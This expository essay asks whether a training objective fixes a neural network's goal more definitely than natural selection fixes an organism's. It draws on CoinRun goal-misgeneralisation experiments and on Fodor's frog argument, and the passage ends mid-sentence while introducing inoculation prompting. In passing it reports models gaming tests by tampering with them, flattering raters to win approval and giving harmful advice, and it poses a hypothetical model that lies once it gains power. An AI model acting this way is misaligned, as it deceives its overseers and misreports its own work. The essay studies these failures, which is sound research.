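# Whether Loss Functions and Inductive Biases Fix a Network's Goal More Definitely Than Natural Selection Fixes an Organism's

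## Two goals that never come apart in training

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by scoring what the network does on examples and adjusting them to improve the score. Many trained networks behave as if they had goals. So do organisms, whose behaviour natural selection shaped without anyone specifying a goal.

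Training and natural selection both act only on what happens in situations that actually arise. Two goals are *coextensive* over those situations if they call for the same behaviour in all of them, even if they call for different behaviour elsewhere. This raises the question of what could make it true that the finished system has one goal and not the other. In 2008 Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind at Rutgers University, raised a version of this question about natural selection and concluded that it has no answer within Darwin's theory. Whether it has an answer for neural network training is disputed. Some argue that the written objective determines which goal a network has, while others point to the designers' intentions or to training's bias towards some solutions over others.

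### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the character on contact. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can have as many different ones as they want.

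Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what a player trained on the game had learned to pursue. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") acts in an environment and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The agent played 100,000 levels over 200 million time steps. It earned 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. In every level the coin lay against the wall at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

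Then the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent mostly ran past it and continued to the end of the level, still getting past enemies and obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, to distinguish it from the more familiar one in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so a raw success rate is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment on 50,000 new levels. Their trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, while a policy that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it 55.50% of the time. They think it plausible that the small difference comes from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and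 they show it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner control at DeepMind. They made the coin invisible, and the agent's reward hardly changed. If the sight of the coin had been steering the agent, hiding it should have lowered the reward. The coin may still have had a little influence, since Langosco and colleagues' agent missed it somewhat less often than their own invisible-coin baseline predicted.

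Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. When Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level, the trained agent went for coins anywhere.

The share of distinguishing levels needed varies. Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, so less than 2% might have been enough in their case, and later work has found cases that need much more. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three small maze games, each with a true goal and a substitute, or proxy. In one, the true goal is for a mouse to find the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese usually lies. They define a level as failing to distinguish the two goals if every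 way of playing that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. With standard training, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals. In the third game, about 1% was enough.

Their theory shows why a few training levels that distinguish the goals may not help. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and these levels make up a share α of training. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best score. If α is no bigger than ε, training can stop with an agent that always pursues the proxy.

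When α is small but above zero, the right goal scores slightly better, and longer training or better training methods can in principle exploit the difference. In the original CoinRun experiment α was exactly zero, so pursuing the coin would have scored no better than the goal the agent learned, however long it trained on the same levels.

Training lacked the information needed to distinguish the two goals, though possibly very little was needed. Armstrong and colleagues, several of whom work for Aligned AI, ran their own algorithm on some unrewarded levels with the coin moved. It produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "reach the right" and "reach the coin". A person could then pick between them by choosing one of two pictures. After that single choice, an agent trained on the chosen candidate got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result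 hard for outsiders to check, and one choice was enough only because the algorithm had already narrowed the options to two.

### How training and selection work

To see why the tie in CoinRun was exact, it helps to write down what training does. A network with parameters θ turns an input x into an output f_θ(x). For each training example there is a number ℓ which measures how bad the output is. The *loss function* is the average of these numbers over the n training examples:

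L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f_θ(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here y₁ is the right answer for x₁, and so on. In reinforcement learning there are no right answers to copy. Programmers instead build the loss from the agent's own play, so that lowering it tends to raise the reward.

Training usually begins from random parameters. The computer runs some examples through the network and calculates the loss and its *gradient*, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. It then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats the process with more examples. This is called *gradient descent*. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the examples come from, together with how often each occurs.

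If two settings of the parameters, θ_A and θ_B, produce the same output on every one of the n examples, every term in the sum is the same for both, and so is the loss. Their outputs can differ by any amount on inputs outside the training set, because the formula includes only training inputs.

Shah and colleagues give a small worked case with no neural network in it. Alice's software assistant learns to book flights by watching what she books. It gives each flight a score by weighting its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, since she dislikes all three and stops most of all. In one of the training examples she has three options:

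| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night? | Score with weights −1, −5, −3 | Score with weights 1, −5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank flight A first, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 describe somebody who likes expensive flights and flying at night. The non-stop flight won in every training example, so the weight on stops was enough to explain each choice, and the examples didn't test whether the other two weights should be positive or negative. An assistant that learns the wrong weights will match Alice's choices until it meets a list on which the two sets of weights favor different flights, and it may then book the flight she would hate most.

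According to Shah and colleagues, the random starting point, other chance effects and the network's *inductive biases* determine which of the tied solutions a neural network learns. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learning process favour one solution over another when both fit the examples equally well. The most discussed is a preference for simple solutions. These biases can affect the outcome even when θ_A and θ_B have the same loss, because gradient descent moves in small steps from its starting point and may reach θ_A far more easily than θ_B.

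Natural selection occurs without a formula or a computer when organisms in a population differ, offspring tend to inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others in the conditions the population lives in. Those variants make up a larger share of the next generation. Over many generations the shares can shift a great deal, and mutations keep supplying new variants.

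Suppose two types, A and B, breed true and leave on average w_A and w_B offspring each. Each generation, selection multiplies the ratio of As to Bs by w_A/w_B. If the types behave differently only in circumstances that never occur, w_A equals w_B, so the multiplier is 1 and selection does not change the ratio, though chance still can.

### Fodor's frog

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor argues that this tie is a more serious problem than biologists admit. The journal *Mind & Language* published the paper in 2008; the details here follow the author's manuscript. Fodor's first example is a frog that feeds itself by snapping at flies. In the frog's surroundings, the small black dots that drift by are mostly flies, so a frog that snaps at black dots gets the same food as one that snaps at flies. Assuming that natural selection established the habit, Fodor asks whether it favoured the snapping for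 catching flies or for catching black dots.

The problem depends on the difference between "selects" and "selects for". If a process selects elephants, and elephants live in Africa, then it has selected things that live in Africa. You can swap one true description of the elephants for another and the statement stays true. Philosophers call a context like this *extensional*. "Selects for" does not allow the swap. If elephants were selected for their big ears, it would not follow that they were selected for living in Africa, even if all and only the creatures with big ears lived there. That makes "selects for" *intensional*, meaning that whether a statement using it is true can depend on how the thing selected is described. "Believes" and "wants" are intensional too. A person can want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet the town's worst driver, even if the mayor is that driver.

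The meaning of "selects for" matters because biologists use the phrase to say what a trait is an adaptation to, and some philosophers use it to say what a thought is about. On these philosophers' theories, known as *teleosemantics*, the content of a mental state depends on what the state, or the machinery that makes or uses it, was selected for. These philosophers were Fodor's first target. They say the frog's inner state is about flies because selection was for catching flies, and he replies that this assumes the distinction it was supposed to explain.

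Fodor says one can tell the two cases apart by asking what would have happened in other circumstances. If the snapping was selected for catching flies, then frogs that snap at any passing dot would not have prospered in a pond where most of the black dots were "bee bees", small metal pellets. Such a claim, about what would have happened in circumstances that never came about, is a *counterfactual*. The actual history of frogs is the same whichever counterfactual one accepts, so something besides that history has to make one of them true.

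Fodor can think of two candidates. He is willing to bet that there are no others, though he admits he has no proof.

A mind is one thing that can settle which of two linked traits is being selected for. Granny grows zinnias to sell at the market, and the ones that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, so she picks both traits together. But she is selecting for price, because she wants the money and may know nothing about the roots. Because of that intention, she would keep rootless zinnias if the fashion changed and they sold better. Natural selection has no intentions that could settle such a question. Fodor points out that "fictions can't select things, however hard they try", and this applies to Mother Nature and to the genes that writers on evolution say "want" things.

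Fodor's other candidate is a law of nature, since laws cover cases that never happen as well as those that do. If it were a law that creatures with one trait beat creatures with another, it would determine which would have won in the pond full of pellets. Fodor thinks there are no such laws, because what a trait does for its bearer depends on nearly everything else. Whether it is good to be green depends on the background, and matching the background is good only if the camouflage that hides the animal from predators does not also hide it from mates. Adding "other things being equal" does not help. A real law of that kind describes a steady relation obscured by noise, but here, he says, there is no more reason to assert "small beats big" than "big beats small", and the world is full of animals of both sizes. Besides, whole creatures win and lose, not single traits, and selection cannot vary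 one trait while holding the rest fixed, as an experimenter can in a laboratory.

Fodor considers the objection that the laws exist but are too complicated for us to write down. Textbooks are full of good explanations of why animals have the traits they have, and these explanations seem to need laws behind them. He replies that they work as historical explanations do, without laws. Napoleon may well have lost at Waterloo because rain had made the ground too muddy for cavalry, though no law connects mud with the outcomes of battles. Such an explanation can account for an event once we know how it turned out, but we can't use it to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, which "selects for" requires. Fodor therefore doubts that there is any such thing as selection for a trait.

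Fodor later took a more moderate line. Replying to critics in the paperback update to *What Darwin Got Wrong*, he and his co-author, the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, call it "preposterous" to hold that there is no fact about which of two coextensive traits causes fitness. They say scientists can often discover that fact case by case, but the *theory* of natural selection cannot explain what the difference consists in. This is much weaker than the manuscript's conclusion. If some fact about causes separates flies from black dots, then perhaps that fact is all that "selects for" requires, and neither a mind nor a law of selection has to supply it. Elliott Sober's reply to Fodor takes roughly this approach.

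The two authors also say in the update that it is easy to tell what a trait was selected for under artificial selection, because we can ask the breeder. Neural networks have something like breeders too. The people who wrote CoinRun's reward would say it was for the coin, but the agent went to the right anyway.

### What "determinate" might mean

The question of whether the CoinRun agent's goal is determinate contains several separate questions, and we can answer one of them without answering the others.

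One could be asking what the behaviour was selected for, meaning which features of the agent's past play caused it to be rewarded. For CoinRun there is a fairly good answer. The game's code gives a reward for touching the coin and none for distance travelled, so moving right earned points only because the coin was there. In one clear sense, then, training rewarded touching the coin. Yet the trained agent ran past the coin, so a definite fact about what training rewarded did not determine what the agent would do next.

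What the network would do next depends on its *disposition*, meaning how it would behave across all situations, including those it has never met. When training stops, its parameters are fixed, and they give a definite output (or definite odds for each action) on every screen the game could show. But the loss alone does not determine which network training produces. An agent that turns back for a moved coin and one that does not would fit the training levels equally well.

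The content of the goal can also be unclear. An agent that runs to the end of the level might be trying to go right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, which is strong evidence that it wasn't trying to reach the wall. But the agent had been trained together with a second component, called a critic, that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall and fell once the agent had gone through. So the agent behaved as if the goal were to go right, while the critic behaved as if the goal were to reach the wall. The test shows clearly what the agent does, but it is much less clear which goal to ascribe to the whole system, and more runs of the same test would not make it clearer.

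Researchers often set this question aside, which is sensible when studying failures. Shah and colleagues call behaviour *consistent with* a goal in some setting if it amounts to doing well at the corresponding task there. Under their definition, several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and the model need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it. Their experiments can therefore show which goals an agent's behaviour fits, but cannot by themselves show that the agent has exactly one.

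The frog example shows the same gap between disposition and content. Suppose biologists have tested a frog on every small object there is, and it snaps at pellets as readily as at flies. They now know its disposition completely, but they can still ask whether the frog is after flies and snaps at pellets by mistake, or is after black dots and makes no mistakes. Fodor calls this the *disjunction problem*, and observing more snaps will not solve it.

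An outcome can be determinate even if the designer could not have predicted it. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The training target had always been both yellow and a diagonal line, so the reward had never favoured colour over shape. Excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, over 102 trials. Nobody could have predicted this marked preference from the reward function. Langosco and colleagues expect prediction to be harder in more complicated tasks, which offer many more proxies for an agent to learn.

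An agent's behavior can also be predictable when its goal is unsettled. Anyone who had watched the CoinRun agent in training could have confidently and correctly predicted that it would finish the next ordinary level, whether it was pursuing the coin, the wall or the right-hand side of the screen.

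## The view that training leaves the same gap as evolution

Some writers hold that gradient descent does no better than natural selection at settling which of two coextensive goals a system has. In a pond where all the black dots are flies, frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at dots do equally well. Similarly, two networks with different goals have equal losses if they behave alike on the training examples. On this view, it doesn't matter that people wrote the training objective in code, because training applies the code only to what the network actually did.

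### The argument from equal loss

The loss depends only on a network's outputs on the training inputs, and Shah and colleagues also make this assumption in their account of training. Two networks that give the same outputs on those inputs therefore have equal losses. Their losses would still be equal if the designers replaced the formula with one that was clearer or closer to what they wanted, as long as the new formula also scored only outputs on the same inputs.

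Equal loss would matter less if training went on pushing a network away from the wrong solution after it had fitted all the examples. With squared error, a common loss for predicting quantities, there is no such push. Squared error scores each output by the square of its distance from the right answer:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [(f_θ(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (f_θ(xₙ) − yₙ)²]

Differentiating gives the gradient:

∇L(θ) = (2/n) × [(f_θ(x₁) − y₁) ∇f_θ(x₁) + … + (f_θ(xₙ) − yₙ) ∇f_θ(xₙ)]

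Here ∇f_θ(x₁) is how fast the output for x₁ changes with each parameter. It can be very different in two networks that give the same outputs. But the formula multiplies it by the error on that example, and a network that fits perfectly has no errors. The loss gradient is therefore zero at every perfect fit, so gradient descent leaves the network's parameters unchanged.

A model with two parameters, a and b, can show this. Suppose it has to predict where a character should stop, given the position c of a coin and the position w of a wall. Its output is a × c + b × w, and the right answer is always c. In the three training examples, the coin and the wall are together at position 1, 2 or 3. The error on each example is (a + b − 1) times the position, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly.

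| a | b | Where the character stops | Training loss | Gradient | Output when the coin is at 1 and the wall at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | at the coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | at the wall | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| ½ | ½ | halfway between them | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The designers wanted 1 in the last column, and their formula was correct in every case. If they had included the last column in training, only the first row would have fit the data, because this model is so simple. A large neural network can fit the extra example and still differ from the intended solution on some other input.

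Training doesn't stop like this with every loss. Classifiers and language models usually train on −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Since p stays below 1, the loss stays above zero, and training continues to change the parameters even when the network gets every answer right. It may also change two networks with equal losses in different directions, because ∇f_θ can differ between them. Some developers also add a penalty for large parameters, so the loss no longer depends only on outputs. The argument from equal loss is strongest when the loss does depend only on outputs, but even then it doesn't show that training always stops when two networks have equal losses.

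Fodor compares selection with reward in two footnotes to *Against Darwinism*. He has in mind behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward, not machine learning. He writes that "what is selected for" is "a lot like" what is reinforced. Rewards follow behaviour, and mental states with different contents can cause the same behaviour, so one can't tell those states apart by their effect on reinforcement. The same intention can also lead to different outcomes. In Fodor's example from the nursery rhyme, Jack and Jill may both have climbed the hill to fetch water, but only Jack broke his crown. His fall harmed his fitness, though he never intended it.

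Fodor adds that some behaviourists identified mental states with dispositions because a disposition covers what a creature would do as well as what it has done. A trained network has a definite disposition, but the parity view holds that the rewards determine little of it.

### What counts as having learned the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues provide a formal framework for the parity view. Misgeneralisation can occur when two parameter settings both score well on the training set but behave differently in a test setting. It is *goal* misgeneralisation only if, in the test setting, the model still has the abilities that the intended goal requires but behaves in a way that is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. They count a model as capable of a task if someone could tune it to do the task well quickly, relative to training a model from scratch, and they call this part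 of the definition provisional.

One of their examples is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It got a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it sometimes had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced this bot with one that used a wrong order. The agent followed it and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its inputs included its past rewards. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They don't count that as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent no longer did anything competently.

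By this definition, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" were both goals of the agent during training. But this is partly because Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour. Someone who thinks that a network's inner workings determine its goal could say that following the partner was the agent's goal all along.

The parity view can survive that reply. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, do define goals by inner workings. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search. In their hypothetical example, an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. A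 network that searches for doors and a network that searches for red things would have different inner objectives but earn the same rewards in training, so the rewards could not favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues later found a strong preference for colour over shape in their experiment with the yellow diagonal line, but they measured behaviour and did not look for an inner search.

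Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with evolution. They write that evolution selects organisms, to a first approximation, for genetic fitness, yet it produced human brains that pursue other things, and some people choose not to have children. In a footnote they warn that the analogy will not stand up to intense scrutiny.

### Squirrels, taste buds and approval

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely much more heavily on the comparison. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably wipe out humanity. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why they expect such an AI to have goals that nobody chose.

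They start with squirrels. Many ancestors of today's squirrels starved in winter, and those with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often. Over time this produced squirrels with a compulsion to hoard. A squirrel that cared only about passing on its genes could also have hoarded nuts, as part of a plan to survive until the mating season. But such a plan requires a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to survive winters long before any could have evolved such a brain.

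Their other example is taste buds. Sweet food used to be nutritious, and good nutrition helped people reproduce. Evolution could produce genes that linked sugar to pleasure much more easily than genes that linked pleasure to an understanding of nutrition. Now that people can manufacture sweets, the tastiest food is often bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent similarly tends to strengthen whichever mechanism most easily improves the score.

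They then set this point aside and suppose that training could produce only systems that plan coherently for long-term goals. Even so, they argue, a chatbot's training data would not clearly separate "do what's genuinely helpful" from "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". They say today's models are already learning to seek approval, and point to chatbots that flatter their users. They conclude that developers are in the position of natural selection rather than of an engineer who designs a machine for a purpose, because developers keep whatever produces the right behaviour without knowing what is producing it.

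The squirrel argument and the argument about helpfulness support different conclusions. If the data favour neither goal, as in the argument about helpfulness, they leave open which one a system will learn. The squirrel case is supposed to show that one solution was much easier to reach than the other, which would explain why it emerged. Yudkowsky and Soares have no doubt that the squirrel wants to hoard nuts. They claim that there is a fact about what the system wants, but that the objective didn't determine it. Fodor, by contrast, doubts that there is a fact about what selection was for.

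The helpfulness example is probably not an exact tie either. If human ratings supply the reward, an answer that flatters the user without helping can earn a high rating, so the reward favours seeking approval on such examples. Shah and colleagues would call this *specification gaming*, because the feedback itself is wrong. They reserve *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where the feedback is correct but consistent with several goals.

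Real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences in 2022, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have consisted mostly of harmless questions, on which "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers. But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the raters might have preferred the harmful answer. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. The same doubt applies to the flattery that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, which is weak evidence of a tie unless the ratings were sound.

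### Arvan's argument from finite evidence

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks the problem makes it impossible to align AI reliably with human values. He summarises his case in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion article for Scientific American based on his paper in *AI & Society*. A language model might have learned the rule of telling humans the truth, he argues, or the rule of telling the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lying in pursuit of its own goals. Everything the model did before then would fit both rules.

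The date has passed without any AI gaining that power, but one can write the same rule with a later date. The example resembles Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future time, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

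Arvan argues that more testing will not help, because researchers can only try a tiny share of the situations a model could encounter. They can simulate giving a model control of critical infrastructure, for example, but they can't safely give it real control. He thinks studying a network's inner workings has the same limit, since it also relies on a finite set of observations. The only remedy he sees is to treat AI systems as societies treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

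Arvan is right that finite data fit more than one rule. But a network with fixed parameters responds in a definite way to every input, so his argument doesn't show that it has learned no rule in particular. A given network also can't follow every rule that fits the data. For example, to start lying on a certain date, it would need some information about the date and parameters that made its answers depend on that information.

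The argument also applies far beyond AI. All the evidence that a bridge is safe fits the hypothesis that it will stand until next Tuesday and then collapse. Engineers reject that hypothesis because of what they know about steel, although no finite set of crossings refutes it. Arvan's own remedy depends on a similar inference. Incentives will control an AI system only if it keeps responding to them as it has so far, and by his reasoning no evidence could establish that it will. If it is reasonable to rely on incentives anyway, something besides consistency with the data can favour one hypothesis over another. He also stresses that infinitely many misaligned rules fit the data, but we can infer little from that about what a network will learn unless we know how likely training is to reach each of them.

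### What else can break the tie

In the model with the coin and the wall, all the perfect fits have the same loss, but the starting point and the update rule together fully determine which one gradient descent reaches. Since c and w are equal in every training example, the gradient is the same for a as for b. Each step therefore changes both by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. With small enough steps, training that starts with both at 0 ends with both at ½, and training that starts with a at 0.6 and b at 0 ends with a at 0.8 and b at 0.2.

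The equal-loss argument shows that the loss does not break the tie, but something else can. Shah and colleagues say that their framework cannot predict which goal a network will learn, and that inductive biases will typically make one goal much more likely than another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise say that their theorem about rare distinguishing levels concerns what is possible and does not model inductive bias. The tie may still break in favor of the wrong goal. In the small model, training leads to the coin only if a starts exactly 1 higher than b.

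Reinforcement learning can also break a tie between two goals, because the agent's actions affect which situations it meets. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed along with the shield. One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, so "always prefer shields to apples" did about as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". In episodes of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem, because it had destroyed the monsters during training and so had met situations in which the two goals differ.

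In another of their games, an agent earns reward by cutting down trees, which grow back faster the more of them are left. The agent learns continuously and the game never restarts. At first it cut so badly that any improvement raised its reward, so "cut as fast as possible" and "cut sustainably" required the same changes. As it got better, its own behaviour separated the two goals, because it cut down nearly everything and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees mostly alone when six or fewer remained and to cut when there were more. But when the researchers ran a version in which trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent wiped them out and could not recover.

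Developers can also search for situations that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that favour levels with high *regret*, meaning levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, so it gets more practice on such levels. In the maze where standard training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the goals, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The most flexible method, which also altered existing levels, worked in all three games when the researchers supplied the exact best possible score for each level. It did so at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. When it estimated the best possible score from the agent's earlier attempts, it did worse than standard training in one game.

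If no level distinguished the goals at the start, a method that could only replay levels could not find one that did. The method that altered levels could still succeed if it could move the cheese away from the corner. Developers, unlike natural selection, can deliberately create cases that distinguish the goals. This works only if the reward is also correct in those cases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume but admit may not be true in practice.

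## The view that a written objective or a designer's intention settles the goal

Natural selection has no mind, so for Fodor we can't settle what it selects for in the most obvious way, by appealing to intentions. But people decide what a network is for, write its objective and choose its training examples. They can usually say which of two coextensive goals they had in mind. If a designer's intention settles the goal, then their answer tells us the network's goal.

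Fodor also requires little of a selecting mind. In a footnote he objects to Sober's description of artificial selection as conscious and intelligent, because he thinks neither matters. Granny could be a robot with no conscious states, so long as she selects with an end in view. By this standard, it makes no difference that a computer does the scoring while the engineers are asleep, since they set it up for a purpose.

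### Training as selective breeding

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares say that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because developers choose what a model learns from and what it is rewarded for. Their main example is dogs, which people bred from wolves to behave well around people. By that standard, the breeding went fairly well. Most breeds rarely attack anyone unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people wanted to be aggressive. It would be odd to call dogs a failure because they don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and these critics think it is just as odd to expect AI training to fail because humans don't try to.

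They also see two ways training improves on breeding. A breeder must wait for a useful variant to appear, whereas gradient descent calculates which change to each parameter would improve the score. A large language model can also have concepts that no genome encodes. It can describe what its developers want from it, so training could in principle connect its behaviour to that description. The critics admit that having a concept doesn't guarantee acting on it, since the model can describe a villain's aims just as well.

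Yudkowsky and Soares treat genetic fitness as evolution's objective and point out that humans ended up wanting other things. The reply is that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a fixed target.

Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 50 pale ones and 50 dark ones, and both types breed true. She lets all the pale moths and half the dark ones breed, and each moth that breeds leaves four offspring. Pale moths leave four offspring on average and dark moths two, so the ratio of pale to dark goes from 1 to 2 in one generation. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the two fitnesses, 4 and 2, measure how strongly. These numbers would be the same if birds had eaten half the dark moths before they could breed.

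In the wild, the favoured colour can change. Peppered moths in English factory towns were mostly pale until soot blackened the trees and made dark moths harder for birds to see. Selection favoured dark moths while the soot lasted, and then pale ones again. On this argument, evolution favoured many particular traits at different times, rather than one steady target that humans failed to adopt. One of those traits was caring for one's children, which most people still do. Developers can keep an objective the same throughout training, so they should expect better results.

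One can object that selection always favoured whichever colour helped the moths survive and reproduce, so in a sense the target stayed the same even as the favoured colour changed. Machine learning can have moving targets too. When a program learns the board game Go by playing against copies of itself, a tactic works only until the copies learn to counter it.

Still, the argument weakens one piece of evidence for the parity view. The fact that humans don't pursue fitness is little evidence of what happens when a process rewards the same thing throughout. But a steady objective can leave two goals tied. Suppose some animals always grow long fur, while others grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the warm. In a place that is always cold, selection favours both kinds equally, assuming the ability to adjust has no disadvantages. A breeder there who wanted the adaptable kind couldn't tell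 the two apart, however clearly she wanted it, until she heated some of the pens.

The comparison with breeding runs together several differences between training and natural selection, which a table can separate:

| Process | Is there a written objective? | Does someone have an end in view? | How does change come about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No | Variants arise by chance, and some leave more offspring |
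| Breeding | Often not | Yes | Variants arise by chance, and the breeder picks which ones reproduce |
| Genetic algorithm | Yes | Yes | A program makes random changes and keeps the candidates that score best |
| Network training | Yes | Yes | A program changes all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest |

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection in software. An engineer could use one to train a CoinRun agent by starting with many random agents, keeping those that earn the most reward, copying them with small random changes, and repeating. The written reward would be the same as in the original experiment, and going right would still lead to the coin.

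Random variation and selection can therefore use the same explicit objective as gradient descent. Anyone who thinks that this objective settles a network's goal should also think that it settles the goal of an agent selected for scoring well on it. If gradient descent settles goals more definitely than selection does, the reason must be how it changes the network.

### From the intention to the network

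Granny's wish for a good price determines what she is selecting for, but not what her zinnias are like. Fodor says that outcomes always underdetermine intentions, so nobody could tell from the flowers alone whether Granny wanted money or roots. With a network, we have the opposite problem, because we know what the designers intended and want to know what they got.

Suppose yellow zinnias have always fetched the best prices, and then the fashion changes to red. Granny's intention explains why she will start keeping different seeds, but the zinnias already in her garden stay yellow. Her intention supports counterfactuals about her own choices. Fodor needed those to say what she was selecting for, but to settle a network's goal we need counterfactuals about the network.

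Fodor remarks that intentions are sometimes thwarted. He jokingly asks whether Mother Nature could intend to select for a trait and fail, and whether failing would depress her. Real breeders and engineers can certainly fail in this way.

Two teams could train agents on the original CoinRun levels with different intentions. One team wants an agent that gets coins. The other wants an agent that runs to the right, and rewards the coin only because it is a convenient marker for the end of the level. If both teams use the same code, levels and random starting point, their agents will have identical parameters. The agents will then do the same thing on every screen the game could show, including those with the coin in a new place, so one team will not get the behavior it wanted. One could still say that the agents have different goals because their makers had different purposes, as two identical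 pieces of metal might be a paperweight and a doorstop, but that would be a claim about what to call the agents and would not help anyone predict what they do.

A designer's intention affects the network only through training. Designers choose the data and the rewards, and they can correct the network later. If the first team sees its agent run past a coin, it can move the coins in the training levels and train again, while the second team would leave its agent alone. The two agents would then differ because their designers' intentions differed. Natural selection has no equivalent of this kind of correction, so having a designer matters. But until the first team notices the problem and retrains its agent, the two agents stay the same.

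The written objective is often only a stand-in for the designer's intention. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in *fine-tuning*, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers may score a program by whether it passes tests, or an answer by whether a person approves of it. A model can pass the tests by tampering with them and win approval by agreeing with everything the person says. Developers usually try to fix this with better tests and raters, but these can be expensive or, for very capable models, hard to find.

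When developers train a language model on human feedback, the reward usually comes from another trained network. People compare pairs of answers, and this second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its predictions are then used as the reward. Suppose that in every comparison the more accurate answer was also the longer one. The raters' choices would fit a preference for accuracy and a preference for length equally well, and how the reward model scored a short, accurate answer would depend on how it happened to generalise. The engineers' written objective would therefore contain the same kind of ambiguity it was supposed to resolve.

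### Explaining the behaviour during training

Unlike Granny with her zinnias, developers can state the purpose of a training example in the example itself, and a language model may respond to what the statement means. In October 2025 two groups published tests of an odd version of this, which they both call *inoculation prompting*. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the behaviour they do *not* want the model to learn, then leave the instruction out when they test the model.

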